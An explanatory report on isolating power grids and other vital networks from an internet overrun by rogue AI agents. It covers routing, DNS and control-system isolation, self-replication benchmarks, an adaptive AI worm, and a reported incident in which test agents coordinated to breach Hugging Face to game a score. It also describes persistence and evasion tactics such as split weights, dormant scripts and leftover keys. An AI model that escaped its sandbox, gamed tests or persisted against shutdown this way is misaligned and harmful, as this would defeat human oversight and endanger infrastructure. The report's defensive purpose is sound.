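# Splitting Critical Networks Off from a Compromised Internet as an AI Contingency

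## What it means to split a network off from the internet

Suppose that uncontrolled AI agents are operating across the internet and a government wants its power grid out of their reach. It could partition the network, which means dividing it so that no traffic passes between the part that runs the grid and everything else. Someone can isolate a single computer by pulling out its cable, but a grid is harder to isolate because its control rooms and substations depend on thousands of connections that utilities added over the years to save time or money, and the agents may already be on some of the machines that need protecting.

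RAND, an American policy research organisation, has run an exercise on a crisis of this kind four times, with participants playing the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), players first faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in game time, they learned that the attacker was rogue AI, meaning AI systems acting outside human control in ways their developers and users did not intend. The AI agents were spreading through digital infrastructure worldwide and controlled some water and power systems. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. They wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure, secure communications and a plan written in advance, but they thought the United States had not done the work to produce one. An exercise like this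 shows what experienced people would ask for in a crisis, but not whether they would get it or whether it would work.

Others had similar ideas. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) proposed dividing infrastructure networks into segments and keeping manual controls, so that staff could run water and energy systems on site if they could no longer trust the network. A user of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, asked what states could do to prepare for losing the internet at short notice, and how much spending that would justify. No country has yet tried splitting off networks to defend against AI, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from desk studies, routing accidents, national shutdowns, permanently separate networks, official plans and organisations that disconnected themselves after a cyberattack.

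### How one packet crosses the internet

The internet consists of separately owned networks that agree to carry one another's traffic. For example, an engineer at home in Tbilisi, the capital of Georgia, might want to log in to a server at the power company. The engineer's home connection comes from Magticom and the company's from Silknet, the country's two largest operators.

The laptop has the server's name but needs its numerical internet address, so it first looks up the name in the Domain Name System (DNS), a distributed directory of names and addresses. If it can't reach the part of the directory that holds the address, the login fails even if every cable to the server is intact. Once it has the address, the laptop divides its message into packets, small blocks of data that each carry the destination address, and sends the first one to Magticom.

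Magticom's network is an autonomous system (AS), a network or group of networks that one organisation runs under one routing policy. *BGP in 2025* (Huston, 2026) counted about 77,900 autonomous systems in January 2026, of which only about 11,400 carried traffic for others. Autonomous systems find one another's addresses through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), in which each one announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach. *BGP-4* (Rekhter, 2006) sets out the current standard. A router using BGP stores each neighbour's announcements, picks the best path to each block of addresses, and notifies its other neighbours when its choice changes. Magticom's router looks up the server's address in the resulting table and forwards the packet to the next network. No router holds a map of the whole internet, and Huston stresses that no single authoritative view of its routes exists.

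A network can also take back an announcement by sending a route withdrawal, a BGP message that a block of addresses can no longer be reached through the sender. The router that receives it checks whether any other neighbour still offers a path. If one does, the router switches to that path. If none does, it passes the withdrawal on. A single surviving path is therefore enough to keep traffic flowing, which helps when a cable breaks but makes it harder to cut a network off on purpose. Withdrawing a block also doesn't cut off its addresses if the network still announces a larger block that contains them. Huston reports that the US Department of Agriculture's network withdrew 3,122 blocks on 1 November 2025 to tidy up its announcements. Those blocks were pieces of larger ones, and the next day the department was still announcing about 3.1 million addresses in 23 blocks.

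The short route from Magticom to Silknet would run through an internet exchange point (IXP), a physical site where many networks connect to exchange traffic. Georgia has one, but Obosyan writes in *The Internet's New Builders* that neither operator belongs to it and that traffic between them leaves the country and comes back. (Obosyan runs a competing Georgian provider, so he knows the matter closely but also has an interest in it.) The engineer's packet therefore goes abroad even though its destination is in the same city. A well-used exchange would keep such traffic inside the country, and the Internet Society's *What is an Internet Exchange Point (IXP)?* (2020) explains that an exchange can keep local traffic moving when international links fail. The same organisation's *IXP Tracker* lists 31 countries and territories with large population centres and no reported exchange.

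If the server had been on another continent, the packet would almost certainly have travelled through an undersea cable. These cables carry over 99 per cent of intercontinental data traffic, according to the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. There are about 500 of them, with a combined length of more than 1.7 million kilometres (ITU, 2026).

Much international traffic never touches the public internet's routes. Content and cloud companies such as Google and Meta now account for roughly 75 per cent of demand for international bandwidth, according to figures from the research firm TeleGeography cited by Obosyan. Many of these companies run private backbones that, in TeleGeography's description, bypass the public internet. They also connect at public exchanges, and Hernández, in *Public Peering Remains Important in the Hyperscale Era*, finds Cloudflare at 352 of them. A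 government that ordered its telephone companies to withdraw their routes could therefore leave a cloud provider's own cross-border links running. Satellite links can also cross the border without using the country's cables.

### How control equipment came online

The power company's server matters because operational technology (OT) lies behind it. OT is the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps and substations. The definition in the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, from the US standards agency NIST, covers both the devices that act directly on the physical world and the systems that manage them.

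Early control systems mostly ran over their own wiring, used protocols specific to each manufacturer, and had little to connect to. Over time, utilities moved to ordinary computers and standard network equipment, which cost less and could exchange data with other systems. They then connected their control systems to other networks, generally for good reasons. Office staff could get consumption figures without sending anyone out to read a dial, manufacturers could diagnose a faulty turbine from another continent, and grid operators could get the live figures they needed from neighbouring grids to keep supply and demand in balance.

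The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published *CI Fortify* (2026) with foreign partners as guidance on isolating infrastructure. Operators who follow it have to trace every link from their control networks to office systems, the internet, cloud services, other utilities, and the vendors and contractors who log in remotely. Some of these links run over lines rented from telephone carriers, and others over radio, mobile, satellite or Wi-Fi.

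Shared services are easier to miss than cables. An office server may check the passwords of control-room staff. The control network may get its time signal from the internet, use the company's DNS to find its own machines, or keep its backups on the same storage as the payroll. Sometimes office software and control software run on the same physical computer. If engineers cut the connection without dealing with these dependencies, operators may be unable to log in to the systems that control the grid.

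### Four actions that often get confused

People who talk about "turning off the internet" to stop an AI may have any of four things in mind.

Shutting down the global internet would take away the network that agents everywhere use to move and communicate. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist quoted in NYU Tandon's *What would it take to shut down the entire internet?*, compares it to closing all the roads in the world. Vermeer, at RAND, has studied whether the United States could shut it down alone and at short notice. A global shutdown does not protect a power grid, because it also removes the connections that the grid relies on.

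Cutting a country off at its borders stops traffic at the points where cables, land lines and satellite links enter. This blocks agents abroad, but agents on computers inside the country can still reach the grid, because it stays connected to all those computers. The cut also breaks domestic traffic that travels through another country. In Georgia, the engineer's login would fail even though both ends of the connection are in Tbilisi.

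Isolating vital systems is much narrower. Vital systems are the minimum set of systems and networks needed to deliver a critical service. The Australian Signals Directorate has operators work out that minimum from the output required, such as the megawatts needed by military bases and lifeline services. The minimum can exclude billing and the company website. The public may keep its internet access throughout. An allowlist, which lets only listed users, sites or services communicate, is a weaker measure that people sometimes mistake for isolation. Traffic still crosses the boundary, so an agent that takes over an approved user's account can cross it too.

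Building a replacement network means installing new switches, routers and computers and connecting only systems that are known to be clean. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) thinks that replacing network and computing equipment would give nearly complete confidence that a rogue AI was gone, but that anyone is unlikely to go that far unless the damage had come close to threatening human survival. Vital systems can move to a replacement network if it was built before the crisis, but building one during the crisis depends on factories, suppliers and design software that the agents may already have reached.

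The government in the opening example needs to isolate its vital systems, and may need a replacement network if it isolates them too late. It could do both without interfering with the global internet.

### Physical separation and isolation

Within a single utility, a physically separate network is one that engineers have built to share no active equipment, such as switches, routers or servers, with other networks. Isolation is an action operators can take, in which they disconnect a system from other networks while it keeps working by itself.

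A control network with its own switches and servers throughout is separate from the office network, even if a cable still connects the two. It is not isolated until someone unplugs that cable. If the control room then stops working because it relied on a password server on the office side, the operators have disconnected the network without isolating it. The Australian guidance makes separation a precondition for physical isolation, since nobody can unplug the office from a switch that the control room also needs.

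Cheaper arrangements use settings instead of physical separation. A virtual local area network, for example, makes one physical switch behave like several, but anyone who controls the switch can change the settings back. The Australian Signals Directorate rates such controls as minimally effective and accepts them only as a stopgap.

Long distances make a network harder to isolate. A transmission company's substations may be hundreds of kilometres apart. If the company owns fibre-optic cable along the whole route, it can reserve strands for its control traffic. If it has to rent lines from a carrier, full physical isolation isn't feasible, and the Australian advice is to treat the carrier as hostile and encrypt everything with a dedicated device. Encryption prevents an agent inside the carrier's network from reading or forging commands, but the agent could still shut the line down.

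The strictest arrangement is an air gap, in which a system has no network connection to the outside. Even then, people carry data across on USB sticks and laptops, and malicious code can travel with the data.

### Agents outside, agents inside

How much a cut achieves depends on where the agents are when operators make it. If all of them are outside the vital systems, the boundary provides most of the protection. Operators have to close every path across it before an agent finds one, and then keep those paths closed.

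If agents are already inside the network, disconnecting it leaves them there with the equipment. Disconnecting still has some value, because the agents lose contact with copies of themselves elsewhere and with any outside computing power they were using. But a program needs no internet connection to open a circuit breaker at a set time, and an agent that has taken over the network's management tools may be able to reconnect it. Isolation also makes cleanup harder, because security updates stop arriving, outside specialists see less of what is going on, and the machines that check USB sticks for malicious code fall out of date.

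The worst case is an entrenched intruder, one present in many systems with enough hidden access or copies to survive the removal of some. Gruetzemacher suggests that an AI could split its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, among many household devices and leave behind a small program that follows the news. The program would restart the AI from the pieces once the authorities appeared to be relaxing their measures. The scheme is hypothetical, and he grants that it might need too much computation and run very slowly. The remedy is a clean rebuild, which means restoring a system from hardware, software and data known to be free of the intruder. A power company would have to do that across its control network while still supplying electricity.

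Officials may not know whether AI agents are already inside the network they want to split off. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) contrasts an optimistic case, where a rogue AI has reached only a few data centres that are easy to find and switch off, with one where tracing it is effectively impossible. Planners who deal with human attackers already work from the more pessimistic assumption. The American version of CI Fortify has operators assume that intruders may already have a foothold in their OT, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026). That seems the right default for AI as well, because a plan for agents inside the network costs more but works in both cases, while a plan that assumes they are outside fails if they aren't.

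### The four tests

A partition that protects a power grid, or any other vital system, has to pass four tests.

1. Operators can make the cut in time. The time available runs out when agents get into the vital systems, which may happen well before officials are sure what they are facing. In RAND's scenario about a week went by before anyone knew that the attacker was an AI, and Gruetzemacher warns that some incidents could move faster than human decisions.

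2. The inside keeps working. Isolation forces staff back onto manual procedures and interrupts the exchange of data with other utilities, possibly for a long time. A grid that no agent can reach but that delivers no power is no use to a hospital.

3. The inside is clean. Either the agents never got in, or operators can find and remove them, by a clean rebuild if necessary.

4. The boundary holds until operators can safely reopen it. A forgotten route in a router's settings can quietly rejoin two networks, which is why the Australian Signals Directorate wants operators to keep testing whether either side can reach the other. Reopening is a danger of its own. If agents survive anywhere that the vital systems will reconnect to, Gruetzemacher argues, lifting the measures puts everyone back where they started.

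The tests conflict with one another. Each link that a utility keeps open so the isolated network can keep working is a link it has to guard at the boundary. Checking that the network is clean before cutting it off uses up the time in which a cut would help most. The quickest cuts, such as withdrawing a route or changing a switch setting, are also the easiest for an agent inside the network to reverse.

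## How firmly AI agents and human intruders can hold on inside networks

Partitioning a power grid from the internet protects it only if no intruders remain inside, which depends on how hard they are to remove. To survive outside human control, an AI agent needs a computer to run on, a way to copy itself there, and a way to stay while people look for it. In laboratory tests, models have taken over computers and copied themselves. Nobody has measured how long the copies would last against defenders trying to remove them. The best evidence comes from human spies, who have stayed inside American utilities and telephone networks for years.

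### Tests of copying

In 2024 METR, an American group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, described the threat as "rogue replication", in which agents acquire resources, copy themselves and evade shutdown. Models could not yet do all of this, so UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested the steps separately. Its RepliBench (2025) had 86 tasks in 20 families, covering obtaining resources, stealing a model's weights, starting copies on new computers and keeping them running. Models could already start copies on rented cloud computers and write programs that spread by themselves. They struggled to pass the identity checks that sellers run on new customers and to set up copies that would last. UK AISI concluded that they posed no credible threat of replication at the time. It also warned that the test was better at ruling out replication than confirming it, since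 a model might pass every step separately but fail to combine them.

Models have since combined the steps of self-replication. They have also started hacking into computers instead of renting them, so they have no identity check to pass. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a single prompt, and no further help, to break into a server, find the login details and install a working AI model there. A run succeeded only if the newly installed model answered questions.

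| Model | Runs without a refusal | Took full control of the server | Copied the weights | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) |

The scores of OpenAI's models rose from 0 per cent with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 33 per cent with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, although GPT-5.4 refused the task in 46 of 82 runs. The two Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights and installed a Qwen model instead, so their scores measure how well they can install a model on a hacked computer. To copy itself, a rogue version of Claude would first have to get its weights out of Anthropic.

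When the Claude models failed, it was usually after they had broken in. Opus 4 took over every server but usually failed to move the weights (about 119 gigabytes). Opus 4.5 moved them but could seldom get the copy to respond. The larger Qwen model failed in half of its remaining runs at the step where one agent had to start another to do the copying. Air and colleagues attribute most of the later failures to transfers that timed out and agents that ran out of working memory. Opus 4.6, released within a year of Opus 4, had largely overcome these problems.

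The copies could also copy themselves. Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and hacked its way to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human involved after the first prompt. In a separate series, the larger Qwen model succeeded less often further down the chain, producing a working copy in 19 per cent of runs against the first target, 9 per cent against the second and 6 per cent against the third.

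These were easy targets. Each had one simple flaw, no monitoring, and login details stored in the web application, and the prompt named the machine to attack. Every target also had graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run AI models. Air and colleagues think that finding vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. A critic quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* compared the test environments to soft jelly. That is a fair objection to any claim that these models could take over a well-defended power company, but a weaker one when applied to the copying step, where Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 usually failed even after taking over the server.

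### A worm that works out its own attacks

A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so defenders can stop them by fixing the flaws those attacks use. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe a worm they built that uses an open-weight model to devise a new attack for each machine it meets. They ran it 15 times, for a week each time, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines set up to resemble a company's. On average, the worm gained full control of 23 machines and installed itself on 20. Only 44 per cent of its attempts to break in worked, but the copies kept trying, and one often succeeded where another had failed.

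Only five of the 33 machines counted as having GPUs. Copies on the rest, including small connected devices, could not run the model, so they sent their questions to a copy that could. If one GPU machine went down, the questions went to another. (To save hardware, the main runs used a shared pool of GPUs in place of captured ones. In a separate trial with real GPUs, the worm set up its model on the captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts.)

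The worm also read published warnings about flaws disclosed after its model's training ended, and used those flaws to break into machines. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on three such machines. This is a problem for a utility that has cut itself off, because it no longer receives security updates, and an agent already inside may have read about the flaws those updates would have fixed.

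The worm sometimes rewrote its own code to get around security controls on the machine it was attacking. Guan and colleagues had planned for this by enforcing containment from outside the virtual machines, where the worm had no access. Utilities should likewise enforce a partition from equipment that an agent inside the network cannot reach.

The worm spread through a network where every machine had at least one usable flaw and nobody was defending it. The researchers also deliberately left out features that would help the worm hide or survive removal, so the result is good evidence about spreading but almost none about persistence. Tests of persistence are only starting to appear. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), for example, introduced a scenario in which an automated process keeps shutting down an agent's services, to see whether the agent copies itself in response.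 That process reclaims computing resources on a schedule, which is much easier for an agent to deal with than a team hunting for it.

### When a population grows and when it dies out

Making copies is not enough for a population of agents to survive, because defenders and expiring accounts remove some of them. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, adapted a model from biology to describe the balance. Suppose that N agents work together on an attempt to gain more computers, and that it succeeds with probability p. A success adds κ new agents for each existing one, while a share μ of the population is lost in the same period. The expected change over that period is

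N × (κp − μ),

so the population grows when p is greater than μ/κ. If a success adds one agent for every two already there (κ = 0.5) and a tenth are lost each period (μ = 0.1), the agents need to succeed more than 20 per cent of the time.

If agents work alone, p depends only on each agent's skill. If they share what they find, p also rises with their number, N. The population can then have a critical size, below which it shrinks and above which it grows, even if no agent becomes more capable.

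If something like this holds, a partition could both block movement and split one group of agents above the critical size into several below it, each of which would then decline. The theory would also favour cutting early, while there are few agents. But Crawley and Tanaka offer a toy theory with no measured values, and they assume that the supply of computers never runs short and that larger groups are no easier to detect. The model also leaves out dormancy, in which a copy could sit idle for six months without adding new agents or being removed by defenders.

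### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents collaborated on this scale outside a laboratory exercise. OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents, and many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software through the same internal service. On 8 July one of them found that it could leave messages there for the others.

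About 1,200 agents later used this message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95 per cent were instances of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards against hacking.

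The agents organised themselves quickly. The one that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with a much larger budget. The newcomer issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and other agents passed work further down. They developed conventions for claiming shared tools and for telling one another to stop, though these sometimes failed and led to conflict. "Recruiters" persuaded agents with little budget left to sacrifice their own tasks for experiments that would help the group. The agents did all this only to get a passing score on the test, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how the scoring worked.

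An agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet on 10 July, and the next day agents were running commands on the company's servers. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 production machines, obtained administrator-level access to a cluster (a group of machines managed together) and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single machine to high-level control in several clusters in under 13 hours.

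The attack had mostly died down before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR identified as leading coordinators. METR thinks an outside process ended them but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Some noticed that their keys no longer worked and either waited for access to return or posted the news on the board. OpenAI did not connect its own agents with the break-in until 20 July.

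Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The company used AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions in hours, a job that would usually take days. The commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it ran an open-weight model on its own computers. Operators of an isolated grid would need to set up such a model before disconnecting, since they could not reach commercial models afterwards.

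The clean-ups at OpenAI are more worrying for a partition than the attack itself. Agents had taken over the same software service in late June, and their activity brought it down on 4 July. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked credentials, switched to a fresh installation and wiped the messages. It restarted its tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to leave messages and a new way out to the internet. On 19 July, agents based on a different model regained administrator access using keys and code that earlier agents had left in storage, which did not require any of the original agents to survive.

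The incident is still weak evidence about long-term persistence. The models kept running on OpenAI's hardware, so OpenAI could stop the agents by ending its own test runs. At Hugging Face, they left running only a small script that fetched new commands every five seconds. The episode took five days from the first message to the lockout, and the agents were trying to get a test score, not to survive. Nobody knows how they would have behaved if they had been trying to stay. METR had earlier studied the agents that four leading AI companies use internally, and its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge. This conclusion concerns whether the agents could start such a deployment, not how long they could keep it running.

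### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

Human intruders have held on for much longer. The US government says that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group named by Microsoft, works for the Chinese state, which China denies. In February 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners reported that the group had been inside some victims' networks for at least five years. The victims included communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The agencies believed that the hackers were preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a future crisis. The hackers had mostly used stolen passwords and the administrative tools already on the machines, so they looked like staff and left little malicious software for defenders to find.

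One of the victims was a small public electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, found that the intruders had been in the network for more than 300 days before the FBI alerted the utility in November 2023. They had taken information about operating procedures and the layout of the grid. The utility removed them and changed the design of its network.

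So a single utility can evict such a group once it knows where to look, but nobody can be confident of having found every compromised site across a whole country. Jen Easterly, then head of CISA, told Congress in January 2024 that her agency had found and removed Chinese intruders in several sectors, but that these cases were probably only a small part of the total.

Salt Typhoon, another group that the US government links to China, broke into telephone and internet carriers. By the end of 2024 the White House had counted at least nine American companies among the victims. Researchers at Cisco, which makes much of the equipment carriers use, found that the group had stayed in one network for over three years. In December 2024, months after the investigation began, CISA's Jeff Greene said officials could not be certain the intruders were gone, because they still did not know the full extent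 of the break-in. AT&T and Verizon said later that month that they had secured their networks, but a utility that rents its lines from a carrier cannot check such a claim itself.

Both groups had advantages that an agent might lack, including patient human managers and years when nobody was looking for them in particular. They also kept quiet, whereas the agents at OpenAI caused an outage and set off alarms, which OpenAI's staff did not at first understand. But an agent could use stolen passwords and built-in tools as easily as a person can. Operators would then have the same problem CISA had with Salt Typhoon, because they would need to prove that no stolen access was left anywhere.

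### How much computing power a surviving agent needs

Whether an AI would be easier to evict than a spy depends largely on its hardware. A spy with a stolen password needs almost nothing on the victim's premises, but an agent has to run a large model somewhere, which takes GPUs, electricity and many gigabytes of files. Air and colleagues say defenders could look for big transfers, unusual GPU use, new model-serving programs and network scanning. They add that only a small fraction of servers on the internet have suitable GPUs.

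An AI agent's need for GPUs helps the defenders of a utility more than it helps defenders of the internet as a whole. The computers that control pumps and substations rarely need GPUs. In the test by Guan and colleagues, copies of the AI on machines without GPUs depended on captured GPU machines elsewhere, and a partition would cut that link. Operators could prepare by listing every machine inside the boundary that could run a capable model. The list would probably be short, and they could switch those machines off first.

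Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research, the group behind the copying tests, is more pessimistic. Futurism quotes him as warning that the world is rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. The hardware requirement is falling. Qwen3.6-27B, which matched GPT-5.4's 33 per cent, runs on one data-centre GPU that rents for one or two dollars an hour. Compressed to four bits each, its 27 billion parameters would take up about 14 gigabytes, little enough for a good gaming computer. Companies that work with AI also move models around routinely, so signs of copying are easy to miss there. Air and colleagues found that each new copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of ten days for companies to notice an intruder.

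Forgotten copies are a further problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns of a "shadow population" of agents that an organisation believes it has switched off. OpenAI had a mild version of this problem, even though it owned all the machines and had every reason to search them thoroughly. By 23 July its staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down, but they then found another, little-used version and shut it down on 29 July.

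An AI agent could keep a foothold in a network without leaving a model there. Volt Typhoon routed its traffic through hundreds of old home and small-office routers in the United States, which are far too weak to run a capable AI. The FBI remotely removed the malware from them under a court order in the winter of 2023–24, but the Justice Department warned that a router could be infected again if its owner restarted it without further protection. An agent could use devices like these to store passwords or to run a small program that fetches instructions.

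The argument about computing power therefore applies mostly to agents that are actively thinking. Cutting off resources seems to work better against them than against a human spy, at least inside a control network with few GPUs, but this advantage will shrink as capable models get smaller. A shortage of computing power doesn't protect against a stored key or a dormant script, either of which could remain unnoticed in an isolated network for as long as the partition lasts and let a new agent in when operators reconnect.

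## Desk studies of shutting down or dividing the global internet

If defenders cannot find every copy of an agent, they could try to take away the network the copies use. The direct analysis of doing this worldwide comes from desk studies, in which researchers reason from what they know about the internet without running tests. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) asked what the United States could do alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He assumed that a rogue AI had spread around the world, or soon would, and that a catastrophe was imminent.

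Vermeer considered nuclear explosions in space, an internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue AI. The explosions would send out electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and nobody can know beforehand how many computers inside buildings would survive. The pulses could also wreck the power grid, and other nuclear states might mistake them for an attack. An internet shutdown would be less destructive, and he described three ways to attempt one.

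### Withdrawing the routes

One way to shut down the internet is to remove the routes that networks announce through BGP. Vermeer's plan relies on the Tier 1 networks, the backbone companies that can reach the whole internet by exchanging traffic with one another for free. If they all withdrew their announcements at nearly the same time, most of the internet would become unreachable. They could prolong the outage by filtering out new routes and ignoring their neighbours' withdrawals, as CenturyLink's network did by accident in 2020.

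Even with the legal power to give such orders, the US government would have to control nearly all of these companies at once. No official list of them exists, although rankings by number of customers approximate one. Most are probably based abroad. If only the American companies complied, the United States might cut itself off while the rest of the internet kept working. Monitoring systems would also detect the sudden change and might reverse it automatically.

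Even if the government got control and the routes disappeared quickly, the plan would fail if the AI could build usable routes through smaller networks and private links. Vermeer thinks a highly capable AI might do this easily. The design of BGP supports his view, because smaller networks already exchange traffic directly and one surviving path is enough. He concludes that an attack on BGP might shut down the internet for a time, but only under assumptions he considers unrealistic.

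Vermeer writes, without citing a source, that about 200,000 autonomous systems would have to withdraw their routes to make the entire internet unreachable. That figure is too high. NSRC's *IPv4 R&E Routing Table Report* (2026) counted 77,766 in the global table on 18 January 2026, which agrees with Huston's count for the same month. The error hardly affects the argument, because no government could get 78,000 networks to act together either, which is why Vermeer's plan depends on the backbone companies.

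### Switching off the directory

DNS looks like an easier target because it is a hierarchy with root servers at the top. A computer that needs an address for a name under .com can ask a root server where to find the .com directory. There are 13 root servers, each a group of machines that share an identity, with nearly 2,000 machines worldwide. Twelve organisations run them. Nine are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. Vermeer therefore says DNS may be the more tractable option, although the government would still need all twelve operators to switch off every machine at about the same time.

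The effect would be slow because resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, cache recent answers and don't query the root again until those answers expire. Some network administrators also keep their own copy of the root's data. Vermeer estimates that most lookups would fail after a day, again without a source. The best available check is *Internet Kill Switches Demystified* (Rothenberger, Asoni and colleagues, 2017), which found that resolvers could keep the root's signing key for 48 hours and the signed records used to verify .com and other top-level domains for 24.

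Those figures make Vermeer's estimate plausible for resolvers that check signatures. Each would lose its records sometime during the first day, depending on when it had last refreshed them. But only about 13 per cent of lookups went through such checks in 2017, and the figures don't show how long the other resolvers would last. The agents at Hugging Face needed under 13 hours, so even a day is slow by comparison.

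A larger problem is that an agent may not need domain names. It can store the numerical addresses of the machines it uses, or keep its own copy of the DNS directory. Vermeer points out that DNS solves a human problem, so losing it would hurt people, including the staff of unprepared utilities, more than it would hurt a capable AI.

### Turning security keys into a switch

Engineers have added digital signatures to DNS and BGP to stop people from forging entries. The keys behind those signatures need authorities to vouch for them. In *Implications of Security Enhancements and Interventions for Core Internet Infrastructure*, Goldberg and Forrest (2014) noted that this gives the authorities at the top a point of control over a system designed without one. Rothenberger and colleagues later worked out how a hostile government could use these keys to disconnect another country.

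In DNSSEC, the signed version of DNS, each level of the directory authenticates the key of the level below, starting from a single root key. An attacker with the signing key for one level could publish false records about the keys beneath it. Resolvers that strictly check signatures would then reject everything in that branch, such as all the names under a country's domain.

BGPsec, the signed version of BGP, depends on certificates that trace back to five regional internet registries. If a registry revoked a network's certificate, other networks using BGPsec would refuse its routes and those of every network certified under it. One registry could in theory cut off a large provider and all its customers without physically disconnecting anything.

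For simplicity, the study assumed that everyone used the signed protocols and nobody could fall back on the unsigned ones. This was far from true in 2017. Vermeer cites a 2022 survey of networks that had joined a routing-security programme, which found that only 15 per cent had reviewed or tested BGPsec. These networks were presumably more interested in the subject than most.

A simpler part of the scheme has spread widely. It is called the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), and it lets the holder of a block of addresses publish a signed statement of which network may announce it. About 6 per cent of announced blocks had such a statement in 2017. By January 2026, NSRC found valid ones for 611,778 of 1,026,552 blocks, or 60 per cent. Deleting a statement would not do much, because the routing table also contains 414,664 blocks that have none, and routers carry them anyway. An attacker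 would have to replace the real statement with a false one, and only networks that reject mismatches would drop the route. (The checking software is a target as well. van Hove, van der Ham-de Vos and van Rijswijk-Deij (2023), in *rpkiller*, described flaws that might have let an attacker disrupt all of it worldwide, and reported them to its makers.)

Recovery would take about two days in most of the cases that Rothenberger and colleagues examined. The body that manages the DNS root plans to publish an emergency replacement for its main key within 48 hours, and registries generally update their lists of revoked certificates every 24 hours. The researchers considered this alarmingly slow for a country under attack. But two days would be short for a government trying to hold back a rogue AI, unless the people in charge of the keys helped keep the network down. The AI could also set its own software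 to ignore failed DNS signatures, while ordinary users would be unable to reach their banks and hospitals online.

### Unplugging exchanges and cables

Cutting physical connections would be more reliable, since software cannot send data through an unplugged cable, but there are many to cut. Vermeer cites the Internet Society's count of more than 1,500 active exchange points, and a count from PeeringDB, a database that network operators maintain, of more than 1,000 with at least two connected networks. He also counts over 600 undersea cables. His figure includes planned cables, which helps explain why it is higher than the ITU's 500.

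Traffic is much more concentrated than those totals suggest. Some of the largest exchanges are in São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and Ashburn, Virginia, and many occupy only a few buildings. According to a 2016 estimate, 50 to 70 per cent of all internet traffic passed through data centres in the county around Ashburn. Vermeer thinks that disabling the top 10 to 20 exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt a significant majority of traffic.

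A partial shutdown would leave some traffic flowing, because content companies' private links, satellites and most links within countries would keep working. A complete disconnection would need thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and nearly all governments would have to agree to it. Vermeer considers a complete disconnection physically impossible in any useful time, and thinks that losing every exchange point would probably slow global traffic without halting it.

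Slowing traffic could still hinder an AI, because copying a model takes far more data than sending it instructions. If congestion left an agent with one megabit per second, the 119 gigabytes of weights that Claude Opus 4 struggled to move in the copying tests would take 11 days to transfer, and a compressed 14-gigabyte model would take 31 hours. A 1,000-character message to a copy already running would still arrive almost at once. Cutting the big exchanges might therefore slow the spread of agents to new machines without stopping existing agents from coordinating.

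### Why this doesn't settle whether a grid can be isolated

Vermeer's pessimism applies to a global shutdown. He left out network segmentation (dividing a network into separate parts) and cutting the power to individual data centres because neither has worldwide reach, but he adds that such measures are probably critical to any overall strategy. His paper therefore does not rule out disconnecting some networks from a rogue AI.

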